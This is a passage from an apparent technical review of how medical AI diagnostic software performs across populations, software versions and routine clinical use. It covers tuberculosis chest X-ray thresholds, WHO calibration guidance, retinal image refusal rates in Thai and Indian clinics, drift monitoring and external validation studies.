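| Country | Sensitivity at the shared threshold | Specificity with a local threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, South Africa, Madagascar | Above 90% | 76.7% to 80.9% |
| Philippines, Uganda, India | Below 90% | 64.4% to 68.3% |
| Tanzania | 80% | 47.6% |

Local thresholds made sensitivity equal across the countries but roughly doubled the spread in specificity, from 17 points to 33. If the countries had differed only in the scale of their scores, this would have evened out specificity too. So the software seems to separate sick from healthy patients less well in some of these countries, and no threshold can correct that. In Tanzania the likely reason is milder disease. Only 25% of patients with a positive Xpert result there had a medium or high level of bacteria in their sputum, compared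 with 75% in Madagascar. Another product, Qure.ai's qXR, did better in Tanzania, with 64% specificity at 90% sensitivity, so switching software may help in such cases.

The local results are probably slightly too good, because the researchers chose each threshold and measured its accuracy on the same patients.

The study's AUROCs range from 0.774 to 0.819, and the lowest and highest both equal the average of 90% sensitivity and the product's specificity. For CAD4TB, (0.90 + 0.738) / 2 = 0.819. Calculating AUROC from the positive and negative results instead of the scores would give exactly these values. If the study did this, its AUROCs understate how well the software ranks patients.

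### Thresholds carried from one population to another

In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) ran 12 products on X-rays from South Africa's 2017 to 2019 national survey of the general population. The sample contained 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis and 516 without. The researchers applied thresholds that had worked in earlier evaluations of the same software versions.

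| Product and threshold | Sensitivity in the earlier evaluation | Sensitivity in the South African survey |
|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB, 50 | 90% | 64% |
| CAD4TB, 46 | Over 95% | 66% |
| qXR, 0.441 | Over 95% | 83% |
| InferRead, 0.538 | Over 95% | 76% |

The thresholds in the lower three rows come from *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021), which used X-rays from Viet Nam. Nearly three quarters of the people in that evaluation were 55 or older, and under 1% had HIV. In the South African survey, a quarter of the people with tuberculosis had HIV, and 57% had an abnormal X-ray but no symptoms. People with HIV tend to have fewer cavities in their lungs, which makes the disease harder to see. The X-ray machines may also have contributed, since equipment affected the performance of some products in the Vietnamese evaluation.

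CAD4TB still ranked people fairly well in the survey, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.86, but its threshold had to be lowered from 50 to 3 to detect 90% of the cases. At that threshold, its specificity was 55.7%, compared with 73.8% for the same version at 90% sensitivity in the seven countries' clinics.

Part of this difference in specificity comes from which people without tuberculosis were included. Everyone in the South African sample had symptoms or an X-ray that a survey doctor considered abnormal. Leaving out people with clear X-rays and no symptoms lowers specificity, because they are the easiest to classify correctly as not having tuberculosis. It also leaves out any tuberculosis cases among them, so Qin and colleagues warn that their sensitivity figures are probably too high.

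### Earlier tuberculosis, HIV and age

Tuberculosis can leave lung scars that look like active disease. The South African study reports qXR's accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 and at the threshold each group needed for 90% sensitivity.

| Group | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier tuberculosis | 77.2% | 87.3% | 0.14 | 66.2% |
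| Earlier tuberculosis | 86.8% | 37.3% | 0.34 | 33.0% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the software gave a false alarm for 63% of former patients without the disease, compared with 13% of other people without it. Using a separate threshold for each group equalised sensitivity, but specificity among former patients was still half that of the others. This is mostly because the software is worse at ranking former patients with the disease above those without it. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (2025) shows this more directly. Codlin, Vo and colleagues tested software from the South Korean company Lunit in Ho Chi Minh City, and its AUROC was 0.81 in people with no history of tuberculosis and 0.67 in people who had had it before.

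The evidence on HIV is mixed. Most products had a lower AUROC in South Africans with HIV, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The sample included only 65 people with both HIV and tuberculosis, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. In the seven-country study, CAD4TB's specificity among people with HIV was 46% at a threshold that detected 90% of their cases. The best product for this group, qXR, reached 53%. Diabetes made little difference.

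Age had a more consistent effect. In South Africa, 11 of the 12 products distinguished tuberculosis less well in people aged 55 or over than in people aged 15 to 34. Older people are more likely to have had tuberculosis or other lung damage, so scars may partly explain this difference too.

### WHO's calibration procedure

WHO's reviewers found that the accuracy of these products varied substantially between settings, even for the same software at the same threshold. Many products have no threshold recommended by the manufacturer at all. WHO therefore advises each programme to calibrate the software for its own patients. Its toolkit assumes that the programme has already chosen a product, and sets out a study with these steps:

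1. Define the setting and the people the software will serve. Several clinics can share one study if their patients are alike. A city hospital and a screening programme for miners would need separate studies.
2. Choose a design. In a cross-sectional study, staff enrol every eligible person aged 15 or over in turn. A case–control study, often built from existing records, is quicker but may not represent the people the programme will see.
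3. Take a digital X-ray of each person, record the software's score and test one or two sputum samples. Everyone needs a sputum test, whatever their score. If staff tested only people with high scores, they couldn't count the cases the software missed.
4. Enter each person's score and test result in a spreadsheet, with age, HIV status and earlier tuberculosis if the programme may want separate thresholds for those groups.
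5. Upload the spreadsheet to WHO's online tool, and add the size of the population, the prevalence of tuberculosis and the price of a confirmatory test. For every possible threshold, the tool calculates sensitivity, specificity, missed cases, total cost and cost per case found.
6. Choose the threshold that suits the programme's aim and budget.

The toolkit illustrates the last step with an invented prison service where 3% of people have tuberculosis and each test costs $20. At a threshold of 10, the service would spend about $1.83 million and miss 14 cases, or about 0.5% of all cases, although the toolkit gives 0.05%. At a threshold of 99, it would spend $62,585 but miss 93% of cases. Each case found would cost $614 at the low threshold and $327 at the high one, so a manager who looked only at cost per case would choose the high threshold despite the cases it misses.

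The tool also shows the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which weights sensitivity and specificity equally, but according to the toolkit, programmes should consider it alongside their own priorities.

WHO guidance also advises programmes to keep checking the software after the calibration study, by comparing its results with those of human readers and sputum tests and by tracking the share of X-rays it classifies as abnormal.

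### How many patients a clinic needs

The number of confirmed cases limits how precisely a study can measure sensitivity. The usual formula gives the 95% margin of error as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of confirmed cases. For a sensitivity of 90% and 50 cases, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.09/50), or 8.3 percentage points.

The target in WHO's toolkit is a margin of error of 5 percentage points for sensitivity, which requires 138 people with tuberculosis if sensitivity is 90% and 246 if it is 80%. In a cross-sectional study, staff must also test everyone who turns out not to have tuberculosis.

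| Confirmed cases | Margin around 90% | People to test if 20% have tuberculosis | People to test if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points | 250 | 2,500 |
| 138 | 5.0 points | 690 | 6,900 |
| 384 | 3.0 points | 1,920 | 19,200 |

Suppose a small clinic tests 333 patients, 50 of whom have tuberculosis, and a certain threshold detects 45 of them. As with the 50 uninfected malaria slides earlier, the threshold's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%, a slightly wider range than the formula gives. At the same rate of tuberculosis, 150 of the next 1,000 patients would have the disease, and the clinic might miss between 5 and 33 of them.

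The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the six lowest-scoring of the 50 patients, so one or two unusual X-rays could move it a long way. In the South African survey, increasing CAD4TB's threshold from 3 to 12 raised specificity by 15 points and reduced sensitivity by 9, which is about the margin of error with 50 cases. A clinic with 50 cases would struggle to choose between those thresholds, although the choice would greatly change its workload.

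The clinic could estimate the software's specificity more precisely, because it would have 283 patients without tuberculosis. If specificity were 70%, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Even without sputum results, the clinic can count exactly how many people would be sent for testing at each threshold.

With ten sputum tests a day and 20 working days a month, the clinic would find its 50 cases in under two months and 138 in less than five. Tests for the larger study would cost about $12,000 at WHO's assumed price of $13 each. A screening programme with 2% prevalence and the same laboratory capacity would need nearly three years and about $90,000 to find 138 cases. WHO says this design may be too expensive where prevalence is below about 1%. Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs suggest in *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis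 diagnostic algorithms* (2024) that national surveys offer screening programmes a cheaper source of images.

A small clinic will often do better by pooling its data with similar clinics, or by starting from a threshold set for similar patients, than by relying on its own 50 cases. Even 138 cases may be too few to set a threshold, because WHO's formula assumes the threshold is already fixed. A clinic that sets its own threshold should therefore check it on the next group of patients.

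Many programmes don't attempt the full procedure. Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD)* lists it alongside three lighter options: "set and forget", reactive adjustment and iterative calibration. In the last of these, a programme adjusts the threshold while using the software until it reaches the performance it wants. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues tried a practical approach of their own with CAD4TB in a Manila screening project that began in November 2022. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (2026) assesses whether the method was feasible and acceptable.

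### Lowering the threshold in Uganda

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of results at different thresholds, from a trial near Kampala that screened 52,835 people with portable X-ray machines and qXR. The team started at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, then lowered it to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later, because they had spare testing capacity and wanted to learn how much disease there was among people who scored below the usual threshold.

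| Threshold | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | People sent for a sputum test, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.1% | 94.8% | 54 |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 83.6% | 169 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 found more of the people with tuberculosis but tripled the number of laboratory tests. The tests found one case for every 8 people who scored 0.5 or more, but only one for every 83 who scored between 0.1 and 0.5. Whether the additional cases justify the extra tests depends on how else the programme could use them.

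The team did not test the 83% of people who scored below 0.1. To estimate sensitivity, they assumed that one in 1,000 of these people would have tested positive, based on another Ugandan study. If the true figure were three in 1,000, the national prevalence, sensitivity would be only 65.6% at a threshold of 0.5 and 74.5% at 0.1. Very mild disease in people with nearly normal X-rays could therefore keep sensitivity below 90% at every threshold the team used.

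The specificity was high partly because this study, unlike the South African one, included everyone who came for screening, and most of them had normal X-rays. Specificity for the same product can therefore differ by 20 points or more between studies, even if the software reads X-rays in the same way.

### When local thresholds bring little gain

Sung and colleagues also tested whether separate thresholds by age and sex would work better than a single one. For each group, they found the score at which about 2% of people would test positive, which was 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. At the same specificity of 96.1%, sensitivity was 76.9% with these four thresholds and 75.0% with a single threshold of 0.65. The width of the confidence intervals suggests that roughly 310 patients had the disease, so the four thresholds detected about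 six more of them. With a lower set of thresholds, the gain was 1.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

The gain was small because few people had scores in the middle range, where the thresholds differed. Most people scored below 0.1, and 272 of the 382 people with a positive test scored 0.9 or higher. Using age and sex, which programmes already have, requires almost no extra data collection, but Sung and colleagues say the gain still needs testing in other populations.

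An earlier pooled analysis of patients from four countries, which used older software, also found that country-specific thresholds did not substantially improve accuracy. In the seven-country study, local thresholds brought at least one product to or near WHO's triage targets in every country, but they did not do so for people with HIV or a history of tuberculosis.

Setting a local threshold helps most when the existing one is badly wrong, as CAD4TB's imported threshold of 50 was in South Africa. Once a threshold is roughly right, adjusting it further mostly reduces missed cases but adds false alarms, or the reverse.

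### New versions of the software

Manufacturers often release new versions, and an update can change the score of every X-ray. In *CAD4TB software updates* (2023), Fehr, Gunda and colleagues ran three versions of CAD4TB on X-rays of 9,912 people from a screening programme in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, where sputum tests had confirmed 99 cases. The table shows what would happen if the programme kept a threshold of 40.

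| Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a sputum test | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 27.0% | 20 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 45.9% | 11 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 10.3% | 33 |

The AUROC hardly changed, so the difference is almost entirely in the scale of the scores. A programme that upgraded from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold would miss three times as many cases, and the fall in testing might look like an improvement. To match a senior radiologist's sensitivity of about 80%, the programme would need a threshold of 40 for version 5, 47 for version 6 and 20 for version 7.

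The comparison slightly favours version 5 because the programme collected sputum only from people who had symptoms or a version 5 score above 25. It could not find any symptomless cases that version 5 scored 25 or below.

Lunit's update moved scores in the opposite direction. Codlin and colleagues compared versions 3.1 and 3.9 on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom tested positive on Xpert.

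| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, threshold 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| 3.9, threshold 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| 3.9, threshold 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

With the old threshold, the new version would have required 570 more tests to find 17 more cases. Resetting the threshold restored roughly the original accuracy. The new version's AUROC was slightly higher (0.78 versus 0.76), but the improvement was mostly at thresholds too high for screening. It was largest in people who had previously had tuberculosis, for whom AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73.

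These X-rays came only from people a radiologist had already referred for testing, so other programmes should not copy the 0.480 threshold.

Updates sometimes improve ranking more broadly. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (2022), by Qin, Barrett and colleagues, used 12,890 X-rays and found that new versions of both CAD4TB and qXR had significantly higher AUROCs than the old ones. In preliminary figures from the Stop TB Partnership, at a threshold of 50, CAD4TB version 6 detected 97% of cases and saved 30% of the Xpert tests, while version 7 detected 90% and saved 52%. A better version can therefore miss more patients if the programme keeps its old threshold.

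Programmes rarely know what has changed in a software update, because manufacturers treat the details as proprietary. Fehr and colleagues want regulators to require companies to disclose changes between versions and to give guidance on adopting them.

WHO has since approved more software products but has not set a common threshold. Its 2021 recommendation was based on three products, and in June 2025 it approved six, according to a statement reposted by EATG, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). In a 2025 guideline, WHO maintained its recommendation that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, but classed it as conditional. In August 2025, WHO published new target profiles for screening tests. The minimum for a high-sensitivity test is 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, according to Sung and colleagues.

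A programme that keeps its calibration X-rays and sputum results can run each new software version on the same images and choose a new threshold before switching, without enrolling more participants. WHO's consent template for the calibration study already covers this use. The stored images will become less representative if the programme starts screening different patients or buys a different X-ray machine.

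## Performance after installation in routine clinics

A calibration study shows how software performs when a programme starts using it. Far fewer researchers have checked the same software after years of routine use. The longest record of performance in routine use is for diabetic retinopathy, diabetic damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, and timely treatment lowers that risk.

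A nurse or technician photographs the retina through the pupil, and software grades diabetic retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow and may bleed. The software also checks for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. If an initial check finds the photograph's quality too poor, the software does not grade it and the patient gets no result.

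### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's software could give a result in under ten minutes.

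In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used software to analyse retinal photographs. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images because its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject lower-quality ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. A retinal camera needs a dark room unless staff widen the pupil with drops, because bright light narrows the pupil and less of the flash reaches the retina.

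When the software refused a photograph, clinics told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when the software refused one in which they could see no disease. The software ran on remote servers, so a slow internet connection delayed everyone. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours. Teams installing tuberculosis software in India also had to deal with poor connections, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*.

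During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed refused images alongside the patient's records and clinics no longer referred these patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some people the journey, but it left specialists with part of the work that the software was meant to remove.

The share of refused photographs probably varied a lot between clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for Thailand.

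Many of the software's refusals were justified. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports an earlier test of Google's algorithm on 29,943 stored Thai photographs, of which 15% were judged unreadable by the algorithm or a regional grader. In a sample of images on which the two disagreed about quality, specialists agreed with the algorithm 71% of the time. On the readable images, the algorithm detected 97% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy, and the regional graders detected 73%. A clinic that replaced the software with these graders would therefore give more patients an answer, but more of the answers would be wrong.

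### Accuracy in the Thai programme

Google's researchers also measured the software's accuracy in the Thai screening programme, alongside the nurse study. For *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues enrolled patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its result immediately, and a regional retina specialist then checked every image as a safety measure.

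| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Regional specialists | 84.8% | 95.5% |

These figures are for vision-threatening disease, measured against a separate panel of specialists. The software missed fewer cases than the regional specialists and gave about as many false alarms. The 95% interval for its sensitivity, 87.1% to 95.0%, is much wider than 7,651 patients would normally give. It is closer to what about 1,200 would give, so either the panel graded only a sample or the results differed considerably between sites.

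Clinics referred 31.5% of the 7,651 patients, but this isn't a refusal rate because it includes referrals for retinopathy, macular oedema and poor eyesight as well as refused images. The study also excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph at all, who would have added to the number of patients without a result.

### The audit of 600,000 patients in India

Aravind Eye Hospitals began working with Google in 2018 and has since used the same software on more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu, southern India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) audited its use there with one photograph from each of 4,537 patients. They drew random samples about once a quarter between January 2019 and July 2023, from 45 sites with cameras from three makers. Three US-certified ophthalmologists graded each photograph. Several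 of the researchers worked for Google.

For severe or proliferative retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The software graded four patients with disease this advanced as moderate, but that grade still led to a referral, so it referred every patient in the sample with severe or proliferative disease to a specialist. When the researchers included macular oedema, 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease got no referral.

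These results are good evidence that accuracy held up in routine use. However, the researchers kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. The main figures also pool four and a half years of data, so a temporary fall in accuracy at one clinic would hardly affect them.

The software refused 20.9% of the photographs and the specialists refused 13.1%. The software therefore refused at least 351 photographs that the specialists could read, about 9% of the readable ones. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* reports a separate test with eight kinds of camera, in which 20.9% of 19,408 photographs were also ungradable and the algorithm's AUROC on the gradable ones was above 0.90.

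The software apparently refused photographs from about 12 cases of advanced disease. The specialists found 146 cases of severe or proliferative retinopathy, but four misses and a sensitivity of 97.0% imply that the software graded only about 134. If the refused cases count as misses, its sensitivity for advanced disease falls to about 89%. The clinics' rule was to refer every patient with a refused photograph, which covered these people if they went to the appointment.

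The AI's refusal rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for other patients. Brant and colleagues suggest cataracts and pupils that did not open fully as likely reasons, but they had no photographs of the front of the eye to check this. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye without drops, and used drops to widen the pupils only if all of them failed.

If a fifth of all 600,000 patients had a photograph refused, that would be over 120,000 people. Fewer could have left without a result, because a second photograph or drops may have solved the problem. The number could also be higher, because one unreadable eye was enough for a referral and the audit included only one photograph per patient.

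### What a 20% refusal rate costs

Sensitivity and specificity cover only the photographs that the software grades, so rejecting poor images keeps these figures from falling. When a new camera, a dark room or older patients lead to worse images, more people are left without a result.

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have sight-threatening disease. The software cannot grade the photographs of 200 people, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 95% for the other 800. If these 200 are as likely to be ill as everyone else, 20 of them have the disease. Among the other 800, the software finds 76 of the 80 cases and gives 36 false alarms. The programme refers these 112 people and the 200 whose photographs could not be graded, 312 in total.

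The number of cases the programme finds depends on how many of those 200 people reach a specialist. The table's figures apply if everyone with a positive result does. The last column is for a programme whose refused patients are twice as likely to be ill as the others, which might be the case if they are older and have had diabetes for longer.

| Refused patients who reach a specialist | Cases found, equal risk | Cases found, double risk |
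|---|---|---|
| All | 96 | 97 |
| Half | 86 | 80 |
| None | 76 | 63 |

The software's published sensitivity would be 95% in all six situations. A programme that wants to know how many sick people it finds should therefore count refused patients in the denominator and record how many of them a specialist eventually saw.

The developer can loosen the quality check so that more patients get a result, but more of the results would then be wrong. Brant and colleagues say that Google set the check strictly to protect grading accuracy, and that each institution could in principle have its own setting. A strict setting suits a hospital with an eye specialist on site better than a village clinic whose patients must travel for a day to see one.

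### When the quality check fails too

Like the filters for cervical photographs, a retinal quality check can perform worse under distribution shift. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022) tested a commercial Zeiss product in a door-to-door survey of 11,199 people in 20 parts of India. This was a research study, not routine care, but the conditions were harder than in most clinics. The developers had trained the model on photographs that experts took through widened pupils with table-top cameras. In the survey, field workers with little training used a handheld camera in people's homes, without drops to widen the pupils.

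The software recognised only 65% of the eyes whose photographs human graders found unreadable. The published figures imply about 3,300 such eyes, so the software gave a result for around 1,150 eyes that graders could not assess. It also rejected 9% of the eyes with readable photographs. It identified 63% of eyes with moderate or worse disease, and only 30% of the eyes it put in this category had disease that severe.

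The comparison was somewhat unfair to the software, which graded a single view of each eye while the graders could see several. The graders also agreed only moderately with each other. Even so, the software's accuracy was far below the accuracy in the Aravind clinics. The two products differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the camera and the undilated pupils alone.

### Detecting drift without a diagnosis for every patient

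Performance can also change after installation. In a study that Guan and colleagues describe, seven models that predict kidney injury continued to rank patients about equally well over nine years, but their predicted risks became less accurate. A device that adds a constant to every score has a similar effect, but immediately. Clinics rarely have a confirmed diagnosis for each patient, so they have to look for these changes indirectly.

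**Score distributions.** The clinic compares recent scores, or the share of positive results, with those from a reference period, and investigates if the difference exceeds a set limit. This quickly catches large shifts in the scale. In the earlier bell-curve example, if 10% of patients are ill, the device that adds 0.5 to every score raises the share of positive results from 17% to 29%, which a clinic would notice within a few hundred patients.

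Tracking the share of positive results can miss more dangerous faults. Suppose 2% of patients are ill and the clinic buys the blurring device, which cuts sensitivity from 76% to 39%. The share falls only from 11.3% to 10.6%, because most positive results were already false alarms. The clinic would need about 14,000 patients to detect the change reliably. An outbreak, by contrast, raises the share even when the software is working perfectly.

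Some programmes also use this measure to adjust the software. At 12 breast screening sites in London, researchers tracked the share of women whom an AI system would have recalled for more tests and changed its threshold during the study, according to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. Like the percentile correction for breast X-ray machines, this adjustment works only if cancer remains about equally common.

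Refusal rates can be tracked without diagnoses and respond quickly to a dirty lens, a brighter room or an untrained member of staff. They also depend on which patients attend. In the Indian audit, about a third of patients were over 60. If that share rose to half, the refusal rate would go from 20.9% to about 24% with no fault in any camera, so clinics should compare rates within age groups. The refusal rate may not change when the colour or the type of patient does, because the photographs can still be sharp. A low refusal rate is also not reassuring if the quality check works badly on a new camera, as it did in the door-to-door survey.

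In a **verified sample**, specialists grade a random selection of images, including refused ones. This is the only one of the three methods that measures accuracy directly, but it is slow where disease is rare. The Indian audit drew roughly 400 images a quarter, which would contain about 13 cases of severe or proliferative disease. If sensitivity fell from 97% to 85%, the expected number of missed cases per quarter would rise from 0.4 to about 2, and about one in eight quarters would still have none. A year's samples would probably reveal the fall, but clinics would have used the weakened software throughout that year. Specialists grading from the same photograph will also miss any disease that the photograph doesn't show.

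All three methods require the clinic to keep records. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) note that medicine has no widely adopted standard for recording each use of an AI model. They propose one with nine fields, including the software version, the inputs, the output and, where possible, what happened to the patient. In a pilot in a Swiss intensive care unit, such records showed that the model's estimate of risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results got older, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff at the bedside could not see this fault. For a retinal or cervical system, the records would also need to include the camera model and the reason for each refusal.

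### Changing a model after approval

When monitoring finds a problem, the developer may not be allowed to fix it immediately. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, federal law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan might, for example, allow retraining on images from new cameras, provided that accuracy on the old ones does not fall. In the European Union, the manufacturer must tell its notified body, the independent organisation that certifies the device, about substantial changes, and the body decides whether they need further assessment.

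These rules make some of the remedies in earlier sections harder to use in clinics than in experiments. A clinic can usually choose a threshold if the product offers that setting. Retraining on local photographs, however, produces a model the regulator has not assessed, so the developer would normally have to do the retraining and test the result.

Local checks are still needed after an update is approved. Brant and colleagues warn that updates meant to improve performance can worsen it. A new version can also make an old threshold wrong, as happened with tuberculosis software in South Africa. Brant and colleagues recommend that all companies publish performance data from routine use, and believe theirs was the first large report of such data for an approved eye device. Guan and colleagues cite a study that found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 commercial radiology products.

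### Cervical, malaria and ultrasound systems

The cervical, malaria and ultrasound results in earlier sections come from experiments and trials, none of which followed one system through years of ordinary use as the Indian audit did. The four pilots by Noori and colleagues were in other fields. Some of the failures in the earlier trials would still have been easy to spot with simple monitoring.

A clinic that counted the cervical model's normal results on the Samsung Galaxy J8 would have seen within days that there were none. At sites with poor slides, the malaria microscope's false alarms would have raised the share of positive results, although a clinic might have attributed the increase to the rainy season. Testing slides from a few people known to be uninfected each week would distinguish false alarms from a seasonal rise in malaria, as long as staff made the slides fresh with the clinic's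 own stain.

A clinic can check a gestational-age model without a reference standard by comparing two scans of the same woman. If the scans are 28 days apart, the two estimates should differ by 28 days. A larger or smaller average difference across many women would show that the error changes as pregnancy advances. This check would miss a constant error, which affects both estimates equally. To find one, the clinic would have to compare the software's estimates with early scans, which few women may have had in places such as Lusaka.

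## How often external tests find a drop

Most diagnostic models tested on outside data did worse there than at their development sites. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 83 peer-reviewed studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that tested image-reading algorithms on both development-site and outside data. Of the 86 algorithms in those studies, 70 (81%) lost some accuracy on the outside data, 42 (49%) lost at least 0.05 in AUROC and 21 (24%) at least 0.10. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the full distribution, including the algorithms that improved.

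| Change in AUROC on outside data | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 | 1% |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 | 3% |
| Change of less than 0.05 | 40 | 47% |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

Of the 40 algorithms that changed little, 28 fell slightly and 12 stayed level or rose slightly.

Some of these falls are probably due to chance, because the outside datasets were significantly smaller than the development ones. If a model's true AUROC is 0.90 and the outside test has 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients, the measured value has a standard error of about 0.03. About one such test in 17 would show a fall of 0.05 or more even if the model's true AUROC had stayed the same. But chance should produce as many rises as falls, and AUROC fell by 0.05 or more for 42 algorithms and rose by that much for only four.

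No study characteristic predicted how much performance fell. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reports that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions that supplied it had a significant effect. That seems to conflict with the FAMLI researchers' view that images from several makes of scanner helped their model generalise, but 86 algorithms for many diseases and body parts are too few to rule out such an effect.

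The count covers hospital radiology as of early 2021. Almost half of the algorithms read chest images, nearly three quarters used X-rays or CT, and only three studies collected any data prospectively. An older review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, covered 535 studies from 2015 to 2019 and found that performance fell by 6% on average in the 77 that allowed a comparison, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

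### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Newer reviews mostly cover one disease each and compare pooled averages instead of counting drops in performance. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of FDA-approved software that finds blood clots in the lungs. The table lists its results alongside those of a 2022 review, *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, and two 2026 reviews, *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* and *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*.

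| Task | Sensitivity, internal | Sensitivity, external | Specificity, internal | Specificity, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast and cervical cancer | 89% | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Clots in the lungs | 91% | 89% | 94% | 88% |
| Lupus | 92% | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Response to treatment in oesophageal cancer | 77% | 73% | 82% | – |

A fall in specificity from 94% to 88% doubles the number of false alarms, so the averages are less reassuring than they look. In the lupus comparison, the internal figures come from 20 studies and the external figures from nine different ones. If the teams that tested externally had built better models, the gap would understate how much performance each model lost. The lupus review estimates that a new study's sensitivity on outside data would probably fall between 32% and 99%, so a clinic can infer very little about its own results from the average of 90%.

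The drop shows little sign of disappearing. In the oesophageal review, internal AUROCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUROCs trended downwards. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) found that externally tested models consistently had lower AUROCs on external data than on internal data.

Some models perform about as well or better in external tests. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a 2026 review of software for an eye cancer, found three studies with external tests. AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 in one and from 0.849 to 0.861 in another, and barely changed in the third (0.885 to 0.880). The reviewers think the largest rise may reflect a difference in how often the disease progressed in the two groups of patients. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*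 (2026) lists both gains and drops. The accuracy of a model that reads brain scans rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India, while the AUROC of a speech-analysis model fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups of speakers.

*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a median AUROC fall of 0.09 across 100 studies. This figure deserves little weight, because it is hard to believe that a search covering ten years returned exactly 100 records and that none were excluded.

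### How the choice of measure changes the count

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports tests of several networks on public chest X-ray collections, including some they were not trained on. Performance fell more often, and by more, when measured by F1 score or AUPRC than by AUROC. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a number between 0 and 1, and AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, in effect averages the positive predictive value over all thresholds. Models trained on one collection, CheXpert, lost up to 0.411 in AUPRC and roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in AUROC.

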